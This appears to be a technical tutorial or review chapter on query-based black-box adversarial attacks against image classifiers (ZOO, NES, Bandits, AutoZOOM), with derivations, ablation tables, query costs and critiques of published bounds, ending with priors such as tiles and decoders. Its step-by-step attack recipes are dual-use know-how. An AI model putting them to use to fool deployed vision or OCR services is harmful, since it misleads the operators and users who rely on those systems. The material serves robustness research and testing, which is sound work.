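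### Results on ImageNet

The untargeted test on Inception v3 used 150 ImageNet photographs, a fixed 32 by 32 noise image and a limit of 1,500 iterations, which took about 20 minutes per photograph. ZOO succeeded on 88.9% with an average $\ell_2$ distortion of 1.199. The white-box attack succeeded on all of them with 0.373. (No whole number of photographs out of 150 gives 88.9%, so the final sample was probably a little smaller.)

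ZOO fooled the network on most photographs with 1,500 iterations of 256 queries each, or 384,000 queries, which is fewer than it takes to estimate one full gradient. The perturbations were about three times as large as the white-box ones, but still small. Spread evenly over all pixel values, a distortion of 1.199 is about 0.6 grey levels per value, a change too small for an ordinary image file to store accurately.

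For the targeted test, Chen and colleagues chose a single photograph, of a bagel, because the untargeted attack had failed on it. They made the task harder by picking "grand piano" as the target. They ran the attack for 20,000 iterations, which took about 260 minutes, and enlarged the noise image at iterations 2,000 and 10,000. They then repeated the attack with a different technique removed each time. The query counts in this table are calculated from the number of iterations, at 256 queries per iteration.

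| Version | First success (iteration) | Queries to first success | Final $\ell_2$ distortion | Final objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 15,227 | 3.90 million | 3.425 | 11.735 |
| No hierarchical attack | none | none in 5.12 million | – | 62.439 |
| No importance sampling | 17,403 | 4.46 million | 3.635 | 13.216 |
| No Adam reset | 15,227 | 3.90 million | 3.479 | 12.111 |

The Adam reset clears the optimizer's running averages when the attack first succeeds. By then, the averages reflect changes that raised the piano score. Without a reset, they would keep moving the image in that direction, even though the remaining task is to shrink the perturbation. The reset reduced the final distortion by less than 2%.

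The hierarchical attack made the largest difference, since ZOO never succeeded without it. Chen and colleagues attribute this failure to the size of the search space. Importance sampling brought the first success forward by 2,176 iterations, or about 557,000 queries, a saving of 12%. But this test used one photograph and one target, and ZOO chooses at random which pixel values to update, so a second run could have finished earlier or later. I would therefore trust the failure without the hierarchical attack more than the saving from importance sampling.

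An attack can also succeed without making the classifier confident in the wrong label. In the winning image, the bagel's probability fell from 97% to about 0.6%, and the piano's rose from 0.0006% to just over 0.6%, which was enough to put it first among 1,000 classes. A service that hides low-confidence labels might have returned no label.

Tu and colleagues later ran ZOO on a larger sample of 50 ImageNet photographs, with random target classes and a noise image of about 32 by 32 pixels. It succeeded on 76% of them, after an average of 2.23 million queries per photograph to the first success. Four of ZOO's five authors also worked on this study, so they presumably ran the attack properly, though they were using it as the baseline for a newer method. The result agrees with the NES paper, in which Ilyas and colleagues wrote that earlier targeted attacks on ImageNet took on the order of millions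 of queries.

### When measuring single values still makes sense

Researchers have largely given up on the method for full-size images. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), a paper on attacking software that reads text from scanned pages, rejects it as too resource-intensive to use at full resolution.

Small inputs require fewer queries. A full central-difference gradient takes 1,568 on MNIST and 6,144 on CIFAR-10. In 2018, Bhagoji and colleagues used these gradients directly in the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version. The iterative version succeeded almost every time, as did its white-box counterpart.

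They also reduced the number of queries by dividing the pixel values into random groups, measuring one slope per group and giving every member the group's average. If two values have slopes of 4 and −3, both get 0.5, and the second moves the wrong way. The larger slopes still tend to determine the sign of the average, and the repeated attack reached nearly 100% success with around 8,000 queries per image.

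Finite differences can fail even on small inputs if the scores don't change smoothly. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran a simplified ZOO on classifiers that detect phishing sites and network intrusions using 10 to 83 numerical features. The attack partly worked on random forests, which average many decision trees, but mostly failed on XGBoost, another kind of tree model. A tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses one of its thresholds, so a small step usually gives a difference of exactly zero.

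On the phishing data, the simplified ZOO lowered XGBoost's accuracy only from 0.981 to 0.980, averaged over perturbation limits. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, lowered the average to 0.362, even though it had 150 queries at each limit and ZOO had 980. Running ZOO for ten times as many steps did not change its result, so a tester who had used only ZOO would have called the model robust.

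Coordinate-wise estimates are also useful for checking other estimators, because their accuracy is hard to beat. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) found that random directions need at least as many samples as there are input values to match the accuracy of finite differences, and considerably more in simulations. In *DeepZero*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a different team from ZOO's, trained small networks without exact gradients and got clearly higher accuracy from coordinate-wise estimates than from random ones with the same number of queries. But they were adjusting network weights, and training probably needs more accurate gradients than an attack does.

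*Zeroth-Order Hybrid Gradient Descent* (2020) quantifies the trade-off between query count and accuracy. For an input with $d$ values, the full coordinate-wise estimate takes on the order of $d/n$ times as many queries as an estimate from $n$ random directions, and its error is smaller by the same factor. An attacker who needs only a roughly correct direction has little reason to make the extra queries.

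A tester can check the code for a more query-efficient attack by estimating the full gradient once, one pixel at a time. For a 32 by 32 colour noise image, this takes 6,144 queries. The tester computes the cosine similarity between this gradient and the more efficient method's estimate for the same image. A clearly negative value suggests a sign error. A value near zero may mean that the code has scrambled the order of the pixels, but a correct estimate from very few queries can also score near zero, so the tester should run the more efficient method with many queries.

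## Estimating the gradient from random directions

With 100 queries per step, a single-pixel attack can measure 50 of Inception v3's 268,203 gradient entries and gets no information about the others. The NES attack uses the same 100 queries to test 50 random noise patterns, each of which changes every pixel value. Its estimate is poor, but it contains a little information about every entry.

### From an average loss to central differences

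Natural evolution strategies are a general method for optimising a function without its derivatives. Instead of the loss at the image $x$, the method considers the average loss over noisy copies of it. A noisy copy is $\theta = x + \sigma u$, where $u$ holds an independent standard normal number for each pixel value and $\sigma$ sets the noise level. The average is

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta)\big] = \int L(\theta)\,\pi(\theta \mid x)\,d\theta$$

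where $\pi(\theta \mid x)$ is the density of the noisy copies around $x$. The image $x$ appears in this integral only through the density, so nobody has to differentiate the loss. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is again an average:

$$\nabla_x J(x) = \int L(\theta)\,\nabla_x \pi(\theta \mid x)\,d\theta = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta)\,\nabla_x \log \pi(\theta \mid x)\big]$$

For normal noise, $\log \pi$ is $-\|\theta - x\|_2^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to $x$ is $(\theta - x)/\sigma^2$, which equals $u/\sigma$, so

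$$\nabla_x J(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(x + \sigma u)\,u\big]$$

An attacker can approximate the right-hand side by drawing noise, querying the noisy images and averaging. The gradient of $J$ is close to the gradient of $L$ when $\sigma$ is small, and the two are identical for a quadratic loss.

In this plain form, the estimator is almost useless at small $\sigma$. The loss at a noisy image is roughly $L(x) + \sigma\langle g, u\rangle$, where $g$ is the true gradient, so each query contributes a useful term, $\langle g, u\rangle u$, and an unwanted one, $L(x)\,u/\sigma$. In the bagel example, the loss starts at about 12, so with $\sigma = 0.001$ the unwanted term is about $12{,}000\,u$. It averages to zero over enough random draws, but that could take millions of them.

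Antithetic sampling removes it exactly. The attacker queries each noise pattern together with its opposite, at $x + \sigma u$ and $x - \sigma u$, and the two unwanted parts cancel. In the NES paper, Ilyas and colleagues justify the technique by its empirical record, but the algebra supplies a reason too. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, an earlier version of that paper, write the result out for $k$ patterns and their opposites:

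$$\hat g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{L(x + \sigma u_i) - L(x - \sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\,u_i \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \langle g, u_i\rangle\,u_i$$

The fraction is the central difference from before, with $\sigma$ as the step. So the evolutionary derivation gives finite differences along random directions instead of single pixels. The estimate moves towards noise patterns that raise the loss and away from those that lower it, in proportion to the slope along each pattern.

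### The attack step by step

One step of an untargeted $\ell_\infty$ attack goes as follows:

1. Draw $k$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$, with a fresh normal number for every pixel value.
2. Query the classifier at $x_t + \sigma u_i$ and $x_t - \sigma u_i$ for each direction, and compute the loss from the scores.
3. Multiply each difference in loss by its direction, add up the results and divide by $2k\sigma$ to get $\hat g$.
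4. Take a PGD step with $\hat g$ in place of the true gradient: $x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)\big)$.
5. Stop if the classifier now returns a wrong label or the budget has run out. Otherwise repeat from the new image.

In a targeted attack, the sign of the step is easy to get wrong. The NES paper writes the update with a minus sign, as for a loss, but its pseudocode returns the gradient of the target class's probability. Anyone who copies both as written will lower that probability instead of raising it.

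Ilyas and colleagues give a population size of 50, which is ambiguous. Their text describes a population of $n$ points made from $n/2$ random draws and their opposites, which gives 25 directions and 50 queries per gradient estimate. Their pseudocode draws $n$ directions and queries the model twice for each, which gives 50 directions and 100 queries. The median query count they report, 11,550, is a multiple of 50 but not of 100, which fits the first reading a little better. Reporting directions and queries separately would avoid the ambiguity when reproducing the attack.

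### How close the estimate comes to the gradient

Suppose first that the $k$ directions are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Then $\sum_i \langle g, u_i\rangle u_i$ is the projection of the gradient onto the space that the directions span, and its squared cosine similarity with the gradient is

$$\cos^2(\hat g, g) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\langle g, u_i\rangle^2}{\|g\|_2^2}$$

With a complete set of $d$ perpendicular directions, the squared slopes would add up to $\|g\|_2^2$. If the set has a random orientation, no direction is special, so each accounts for $1/d$ of the total on average. The mean squared cosine from $k$ of them is therefore $k/d$, and a typical cosine is about

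$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \sqrt{k/d}$$

For 50 directions and 268,203 pixel values this is 0.014, which corresponds to an angle of 89.2 degrees.

In a four-pixel example of the rule, the gradient is (2, 1, −1, −1) and the attacker chooses two of four perpendicular directions: A = (1, 1, 1, 1), B = (1, 1, −1, −1), C = (1, −1, 1, −1) and D = (1, −1, −1, 1). The slope along B is 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5, and the slope along each of the others is 1.

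| Directions | Estimate | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | (3, 3, −2, −2) | 0.964 |
| B and C | (3, 2, −2, −3) | 0.964 |
| B and D | (3, 2, −3, −2) | 0.964 |
| A and C | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.267 |
| A and D | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0.267 |
| C and D | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.267 |

The squared cosines are 26/28 for the three pairs that include B and 2/28 for the other three. Their mean is 1/2, which equals $k/d$ for $k = 2$ directions and $d = 4$ pixels. Measuring all four directions recovers the gradient exactly.

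In the four-pixel example, the quality of the estimate depends on whether the attacker happens to pick B. Random directions in an image with hundreds of thousands of pixels are very rarely as good as B, so nearly every draw is about equally poor. With 50 directions, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient typically varies by only about 10% from one draw to the next.

Directions drawn from a normal distribution are not exactly perpendicular, but in 268,203 dimensions the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.002. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) proves a formula for the error of such an estimate after the best possible rescaling, assuming unit-length directions and a very small step. For uniformly random directions, the formula gives a squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient of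 about $k/(d+k-1)$, which the table uses. This is nearly $k/d$ when $k$ is small compared with $d$. The right-hand column applies to a CIFAR-10 image or to ZOO's smallest noise image.

| Directions | Queries | Cosine, 268,203 values | Cosine, 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.014 | 0.127 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.374 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.135 | 0.787 |

A step with 50 directions takes 100 queries on either image, but its estimate is nine times better aligned with the gradient on the smaller one. Doubling the cosine takes four times as many directions. In the last entry, 5,000 random directions give a cosine of only 0.787 because they overlap, while 3,072 single-pixel measurements would give the exact gradient.

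Tu and colleagues also bound the error of an averaged random estimate, but their bound is less informative because it never falls below twice the squared length of the gradient, however many directions the attacker measures. An estimate of all zeros has an error of only half that. Their experiments illustrate the effect of dimension better. AutoZOOM measures one direction per step until it first succeeds. Using a noise image with about 1% as many pixel values as an ImageNet image, it succeeded on all 50 photographs after an average of 14,229 queries. On the full-size input, it didn't succeed within 200,000 queries.

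Testers can also use the rule to predict the cosine they should see when they check their code against a true gradient. For 50 directions on Inception v3, it is 0.014. Scrambled pixels would give values around zero, with a typical size of 0.002, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

### Why a poor direction is enough

Even a poor estimate never points downhill, because its inner product with the gradient is $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \langle g, u_i\rangle^2$, an average of squares, which can't be negative. In the four-pixel example, the estimate (1, 0, 1, 0) leads uphill, although it raises the third pixel when it should lower it. Rounding, noise in the scores or too large a step can break this guarantee, but otherwise a small enough step along the estimate does not lower the loss.

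Over many steps the useful parts add up, while the random parts largely cancel. Suppose the gradient stayed the same for 100 steps of equal length, each based on 50 new random directions. The useful part of the total movement would be 100 times that of one step, but the random part only about 10 times. The cosine between the total movement and the gradient would then be about 0.14, the same as for one estimate from 5,000 directions. In a real attack the gain is smaller, because the gradient changes between steps and the $\ell_\infty$ limit clips many of the moves. Ilyas and colleagues also mention momentum, which carries part of each earlier estimate into the next step, though their printed update omits it.

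In the Bandits paper, Ilyas and colleagues tested how accurate a gradient estimate an attack needs, using a single sign step of $\epsilon = 0.05$ on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. They computed the true gradient, kept the correct signs for a chosen share of the pixel values and gave the rest random signs. When they kept the correct signs for a randomly chosen 20% of the values, the step fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images.

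In the test, 20% of the signs were known and the rest were random. Half of the random signs are correct by chance, so about 60% of all signs agreed with the gradient. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, one NES estimate from 50 directions gets only about 50.4% of the signs right, which is like knowing 0.9% of them and guessing the rest. Matching the test's 60% in a single estimate would take roughly 28,000 directions, or about 57,000 queries. The test therefore shows that a successful perturbation can consist mostly of noise, but not that one NES estimate is enough to fool a classifier. The attack builds up such a perturbation over many steps.

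The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues explains why the noise does so little harm. Randomly raising or lowering a pixel value is as likely to increase the loss as to decrease it by the same amount, so over 268,203 values these changes nearly cancel. The 20% of correct signs have about a fifth of the effect of a fully correct step, the same as a fully correct one with $\epsilon = 0.01$, or about 2.5 grey levels. The best-known example from Goodfellow and colleagues needed a change of only one grey level.

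The 60% may somewhat overstate the effect, because the images are described only as random, and Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of ImageNet without an attack. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, repeated the test on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, again with 1,000 images each. They used the correct signs for the 30% of values with the largest gradient entries and found about 70% misclassification on all three datasets. This is easier than using the correct signs for a random 30%, since the largest 30% of entries account for almost 60% of a sign step's effect if the entries follow a bell curve. An attacker doesn't know in advance which entries are largest, although a random-direction estimate is more likely to get the sign right for a large entry than for a small one.

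The $\ell_\infty$ limit favours random directions in another way, because it lets every pixel value move by the full $\eta$, while a single-pixel attack moves only the values it has measured. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a sign step based on an estimate with cosine 0.014 raises the loss by about 1.4% as much as a step with perfect signs. Measuring the gradient exactly at 50 random pixel values and moving only those by $\eta$ achieves 50/268,203 of the full effect, or about 0.02%. The dense estimate therefore raises the loss roughly 70 times as much with the same number of queries. Random directions do not reveal more about the gradient, since 50 randomly chosen pixel values also give a mean squared cosine of $k/d$.

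Adam has a similar effect because its step size also depends little on the size of a slope. This probably explains much of the gap Tu and colleagues found between AutoZOOM's 14,229 queries and ZOO's 2.23 million, since both attacks used Adam and noise images of the same size.

The same arithmetic makes large images less of an obstacle to an $\ell_\infty$ attack than the $k/d$ rule suggests. A sign step changes $d$ values, so its $\ell_2$ length is $\eta\sqrt{d}$. The cosine falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the two factors cancel:

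$$\text{rise in loss per step} \approx 0.8\,\eta\sqrt{k}\,\|g\|_2$$

Under an $\ell_2$ limit the step length is fixed, so nothing offsets the factor $\sqrt{k/d}$, and the rise in the loss is $\eta\,\|g\|_2\sqrt{k/d}$. If $k$ and $\|g\|_2$ stay the same, this rise shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$ for larger images.

### Least squares and the claim of optimality

Could the attacker get a better estimate from the same measurements? In the Bandits paper, Ilyas and colleagues answer this by treating the problem as linear regression. Let the matrix $A$ have the $k$ directions as its rows, scaled so that each has an expected squared length of 1, and let $y = Ag$ be the measured slopes. These are $k$ equations with $d$ unknowns, so infinitely many gradients fit them. Minimum-norm least squares picks the shortest one. Up to a scale factor, the two estimates are

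$$\hat x_{\mathrm{LSQ}} = A^T(AA^T)^{-1}y \qquad\qquad \hat x_{\mathrm{NES}} = A^T y$$

The two estimates differ only by the matrix $(AA^T)^{-1}$, which corrects for overlap between the directions. When $k$ is far below $d$, the directions hardly overlap, so $AA^T$ is close to the identity and the estimates are nearly equal. In the four-pixel example, the directions are exactly perpendicular, so both estimates point the same way.

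Ilyas and colleagues then cite two results in favour of least squares. If the attacker measures as many directions as there are pixel values, with independent normal errors, least squares has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator. With far fewer measurements, the shortest solution has the smallest variance among estimators that fit the measurements exactly. They conclude that NES is also close to optimal, as long as the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance.

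A symmetry argument gives a similar result. If every direction of the gradient is equally likely, then $k$ slopes give no information about the part of the gradient perpendicular to the measured directions. No estimate made from these slopes can achieve a mean squared cosine above $k/d$, even if each direction is chosen using earlier results.

Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar entries in a real gradient, so an attacker can treat each tile of pixels as a single unknown. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly take another approach. Their attack, SignHunter, estimates only the signs of the gradient's entries. It starts from a random vector of signs, flips all of them, then each half, then each quarter and so on, and keeps a flip if the loss rises. With a budget of 10,000 queries, they report fewer failures and fewer queries than with NES and other attacks of the time, and they stress that SignHunter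 uses no prior knowledge about the data.

This doesn't refute the $k/d$ limit, which also applies to sign vectors. More likely, SignHunter benefits from structure in real gradients that it isn't explicitly given. It flips whole blocks of adjacent values at once, which works well if the gradient tends to have the same sign across a block. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) notes that SignHunter also measures the loss at the full perturbation of size $\epsilon$, so it isn't limited to the slope at the current image.

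The printed guarantee that NES matches least squares is much weaker than the claim it supports. For $d = 300{,}000$ and $k = 100$, Ilyas and colleagues give the bound

$$\langle \hat x_{\mathrm{LSQ}}, g\rangle - \langle \hat x_{\mathrm{NES}}, g\rangle \leq \tfrac{5}{4}\,\|g\|_2^2$$

But the least-squares estimate is a projection of $g$, so its inner product with $g$ is at most $\|g\|_2^2$, and the inner product for NES can't be negative. The difference is therefore at most $\|g\|_2^2$ for any set of directions, and a bound of 1.25 times that amount adds no information. For $k = 10$ the printed bound is half of $\|g\|_2^2$, which does add some information but is still far larger than the typical inner product of $k/d$, or about 0.00003, times $\|g\|_2^2$.

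Most of the slack comes from one step of the proof, which bounds each of the $k$ squared slopes in the sum $\|Ag\|_2^2$ but then multiplies by $d$ instead of $k$. In this case, that loosens the bound by a factor of 3,000.

The claim itself survives. The proof's first inequality is

$$\langle \hat x_{\mathrm{LSQ}}, g\rangle - \langle \hat x_{\mathrm{NES}}, g\rangle \leq \big\|(AA^T)^{-1} - I\big\|\,\|Ag\|_2^2$$

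and $\|Ag\|_2^2$ is itself the inner product for NES. Dividing by it gives the *relative* difference, which is at most $\|(AA^T)^{-1} - I\|$. For random normal directions, the eigenvalues of $AA^T$ lie roughly between $(1 - \sqrt{k/d})^2$ and $(1 + \sqrt{k/d})^2$, or between 0.964 and 1.037 here. The inner product for least squares is therefore at most about 4% larger than the one for NES. (This is an own calculation, and the 4% does not appear in the Bandits paper.) Replacing NES with exact least squares would gain an attacker almost nothing.

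### Results with full scores

In the NES paper's main test, the attacker could see every class's score. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception v3 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the same settings throughout and a cap of a million queries. The attacks succeeded on 99.2% of the photographs, with a median of 11,550 queries. That is about 2% of the queries needed to estimate one full gradient by central differences, and would have cost about \$22 at Clarifai's 2018 price.

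The high success rate depends on the large query cap. Fewer than half of these targeted attacks would have succeeded within the 10,000-query budget that the Bandits paper uses. Some images took far more queries than the median. The 2017 version, which reports the same success rate on the same kind of test, gives a mean of 24,780 queries, more than twice the later median. Both versions plot the full distribution of query counts, which a tester with a fixed budget needs.

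Ilyas and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 network in 2017 and succeeded on 99.6% of 1,000 images, with a mean of 4,910 queries. An ImageNet input has 87 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, but the ImageNet attack took only five times as many queries. This is consistent with the cancellation under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, although the networks and the number of classes also differed.

Both versions describe NES as two to three orders of magnitude more query-efficient than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO. Neither includes a direct comparison, because ZOO minimises $\ell_2$ distortion while NES works within a fixed $\ell_\infty$ limit. Tu and colleagues later found that ZOO used 2.23 million queries, about 90 times the 2017 mean for NES, so the lower end of the range looks about right.

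The estimator also works when the loss is itself an average. Ilyas and colleagues made ten images that still fooled Inception v3 when rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction. The attack maximised the average log probability of the target class over random rotations, with a looser perturbation limit of 0.1. On average, the model gave the target label to 95.7% of each image's rotated copies, but the attacks took a mean of 3.78 million queries per image, about 150 times as many as without the rotations.

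### The same estimator on a text reader

The method is still in use. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* adapts six score-based attacks, including NES with the same antithetic normal directions.

In August 2026, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* applied the estimator to DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads an image of a page and returns its text. The attacker sees only this text, not the model's scores. The loss therefore measures the similarity between two strings as twice the total length of their matching passages, divided by their combined length. It is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. An untargeted attack tries to lower the similarity to the original transcription, and a targeted attack tries to raise the similarity to a text the attacker chooses.

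Each step used four random directions, which took eight queries, plus one more to evaluate the new image. With the initial query, twenty steps took at most 181 queries per page. The paper emphasises that the number of queries per step does not depend on the image size. That is correct, but the $k/d$ rule implies that so few directions estimate the gradient poorly. On a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, four directions give a cosine of about 0.001, and all 80 directions in a full run together give about 0.005. The rule also assumes a smooth loss, but the returned text may not change at all when the image changes slightly.

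The pilot results were correspondingly weak. With a limit of 8 grey levels, none of the nine completed English pages met the success criterion of a similarity of 0.05 or less. The targeted runs on Chinese pages didn't change the returned text. The similarity fell to 0.057 on one of the model's official demonstration pages, which the pilot excluded. On that page, the model's output became repetitive and grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters.

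It is unclear how much of this damage the gradient estimate caused. The planned comparisons with random noise and ordinary JPEG compression were not yet complete, and a model that falls into a loop after an optimised perturbation might also do so after a random one. The nine failures do not establish that the model is robust either, since they are statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 28%, even at this small budget.

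## What is known about the gradient before any query

Least squares and NES are close to optimal only when the attacker knows nothing in advance about the gradient's direction. In practice, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries, and the gradient changes little from one attack step to the next. An attacker can use both patterns to choose better directions to measure.

In the Bandits paper, Ilyas and colleagues write the attacker's task as finding the unit vector $\hat g$ that maximises

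$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat g^T g \mid I\big]$$

from a limited number of queries, where $g$ is the true gradient and $I$ is whatever the attacker knows beforehand. If $I$ is empty, the $k/d$ rule applies. If $I$ makes some directions more likely than others, measuring along the likely ones gives a better estimate from the same number of queries. They call such knowledge a prior. A data-dependent prior comes from the structure of the input, and a time-dependent prior from the earlier steps of the attack.

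### Neighbouring pixels

Ilyas and colleagues computed the true gradient for 5,000 random ImageNet images to find out how similar neighbouring gradient entries are. They divided each gradient into square tiles, replaced every entry with its tile's average (separately for each colour), and measured the cosine similarity between the result and the original. The similarity stayed relatively high even for large tiles. They conclude that an attacker can treat each tile as a single unknown and still find roughly the right direction.

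In the four-pixel example, the gradient was (2, 1, −1, −1). Suppose the attacker groups the first two pixels into one tile and the last two into another. The slope is 3 along (1, 1, 0, 0) and −2 along (0, 0, 1, 1), so the estimate is (1.5, 1.5, −1, −1), which has a cosine of 0.964 with the gradient. Two directions picked at random from the earlier set of four gave 0.964 half the time and 0.267 otherwise. Any two perpendicular directions that are constant within each tile give 0.964, because they span all the images that are constant within each tile.

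Tiles that group the wrong pixels make the gradient estimate worse. If the attacker pairs the first pixel with the third and the second with the fourth, the estimate is (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) and its cosine with the true gradient is 0.267. More measurements with these tiles cannot improve the cosine.

The number of queries saved depends on the size of the tiles and on how much of the gradient survives the averaging. Let $s$ be the side of a tile in pixels, $\bar g$ the tiled gradient and $c$ its cosine similarity with $g$. Tiling leaves about $d/s^2$ unknowns, so $k$ random tile patterns give an estimate whose cosine with $\bar g$ is about $\sqrt{ks^2/d}$. Averaging over tiles is a projection, so for any estimate that is constant within tiles, the cosine with $g$ is the cosine with $\bar g$ times $c$:

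$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx s\,c\,\sqrt{k/d}$$

Without tiles the cosine is $\sqrt{k/d}$. To reach the same cosine, an attacker with tiles therefore needs fewer queries by a factor of $s^2c^2$.

Ilyas and colleagues use tiles of 6 by 6 pixels in their attack, which cuts the number of unknowns by a factor of 36. The number of queries falls by the same factor only if $c = 1$. It falls by a factor of 9 at $c = 0.5$ and 2.25 at $c = 0.25$, and it does not fall at all at $c = 1/6$.

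A gradient with no structure would also have $c = 1/6$, because the average of 36 unrelated entries is typically a sixth as large as one entry. So tiling such a gradient does not make the estimate worse as long as the attacker measures far fewer directions than there are tiles. Tiling worsens it only if neighbouring entries tend to have opposite signs, as in the bad pairing above, or if the attacker has enough queries for the cosine to approach its maximum, $c$.

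An attacker usually keeps the number of queries per step fixed, so the benefit is fewer steps, and the total number of queries falls by a factor closer to $sc$ than to $s^2c^2$. Cheng and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with 50 random directions per step, first on the full image and then on 50 × 50 × 3 tiles, which are about 6 pixels wide. The average number of queries fell from 1,309 to 910, a factor of 1.4. If the number of steps is inversely proportional to the cosine, $c$ is about 0.24. This estimate is crude, because the averages cover only successful attacks and the attack with tiles succeeded slightly more often. But it suggests a useful gain, well short of the 36-fold reduction in unknowns.

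An attacker can make the same assumption without fixed tile borders. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco et al., 2025) estimates a sparse set of gradient entries and spreads them to the surrounding pixels with a Gaussian blur.

### Why sparsity did not help

Compressed sensing, a signal-processing technique, can recover a long vector from relatively few measurements if most of its entries are zero, or if it is a weighted sum of a few patterns from a known basis. If gradients were sparse in either sense, an attacker could recover one almost exactly with far fewer than $d$ queries.

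Ilyas and colleagues looked for a basis in which gradients are sparse, using the gradients of a normally trained Inception v3 on 5,000 ImageNet validation images. They tried single pixels, wavelets (localised wave patterns common in image compression) and a basis fitted by principal component analysis. They measured how much of the gradient's length the largest components accounted for in each basis, and none made the gradients sparse. They acknowledge that a suitable basis may still exist.

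Tiling requires much less structure in the gradient than compressed sensing does. At $c = 0.5$, the 7,500 tile directions make up about 3% of all directions and hold a quarter of the gradient's squared length. Such a gradient is far from sparse, but tiling still reduces the number of queries ninefold. The attacker also knows beforehand which directions to measure, whereas with compressed sensing it would have to work out which patterns are present.

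### The gradient at the previous step

The time-dependent prior relies on the gradient changing slowly during an attack. Ilyas and colleagues ran NES attacks on 1,000 random ImageNet images and computed the true gradient at every step, though the attacks did not use it. The cosine similarity between gradients at consecutive steps was typically about 0.9.

The attacker can't exploit all of this, since they have only an estimate of the previous gradient. If that estimate had a cosine of 0.014 with the previous gradient, as with 50 random directions on Inception v3, its cosine with the new gradient is about 0.9 × 0.014, or 0.012. This is almost as good as a new estimate from 100 queries, and it requires no further queries.

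The advantage accumulates over several steps. Suppose each step measures $k$ new directions and also the slope along the old estimate, then combines the results. When the cosines are small, their squares add. With a cosine of $\rho$ between consecutive gradients, the squared cosine of the estimate settles where

$$a^2 = \rho^2 a^2 + \frac{k}{d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \sqrt{\frac{k}{d\,(1 - \rho^2)}}$$

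For $\rho = 0.9$, memory raises the cosine from 0.014 to 0.031, a factor of 2.3. Reaching 0.031 in a single step without memory would take about five times as many queries. Memory would multiply the cosine by seven at $\rho = 0.99$ but raise it by only about 15% at $\rho = 0.5$. This calculation assumes that the errors in the old estimate are unrelated to the change in the gradient.

Larger steps should make consecutive gradients less alike. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the measurement with steps of $\ell_2$ length up to 4.0, the typical limit for a whole perturbation, and still found a significant correlation. An $\ell_\infty$ attack may take longer steps. For example, moving every value of an Inception v3 input by 0.01, the step size in the NES paper, gives a step of $\ell_2$ length about 5.2.

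The measured 0.9 may also not hold for more accurate attacks. NES steps are mostly noise, so the test measured how the gradient changes as the image moves in a largely random direction. A more accurate attack moves along the gradient, where the loss may curve more sharply.

A time-dependent prior misleads the attacker when the gradient changes abruptly. With a margin loss, this can happen when a different wrong class becomes the strongest competitor, because the loss then compares a different pair of logits. The stored estimate is still of the gradient for the old pair, and the attack needs several steps of new measurements to replace it.

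### Priors that take preparation

The tile and previous-gradient priors require no preparation. Other priors contain more information, but the attacker must first collect images, train a model or query the target.

| Prior | What the attacker needs | Extra queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles | a choice of tile size | none |
| Previous gradient | an attack in progress | few or none |
| Autoencoder | unlabelled images and training time | none |
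| Pixel covariance | a few other images to query | about 100, once per classifier |
| Surrogate gradient | a trained model for the same task | about two per step |

### A learned space of perturbations

Tiles restrict the perturbation to blocks, and ZOO's enlarged noise image restricts it to smooth patches. In AutoZOOM, Tu and colleagues let a neural network learn the restriction. They train an autoencoder, which compresses an image to a short vector and then reconstructs the image from it, using unlabelled images that are neither the target's training data nor the images to attack. The attack keeps only the second half, the decoder $D$. It searches for a short vector $\delta'$ and submits

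$$x = x_0 + D(\delta')$$

The idea of using a decoder comes from an observation, attributed to Goodfellow and colleagues, that successful perturbations often resemble a faint shape of the target class. A decoder trained to generate images might produce such shapes more easily than a plain resizer.

Tu and colleagues compared the decoder with bilinear enlargement in targeted attacks. On CIFAR-10, the decoder reduced the average number of queries to the first success from 624 to 259, although the resulting perturbations were about a quarter larger. The average fell from 612 to 510 on MNIST and from 14,229 to 13,525 on ImageNet, a reduction of only 5%. They recommend bilinear enlargement as the practical choice for robustness tests because it needs no training.

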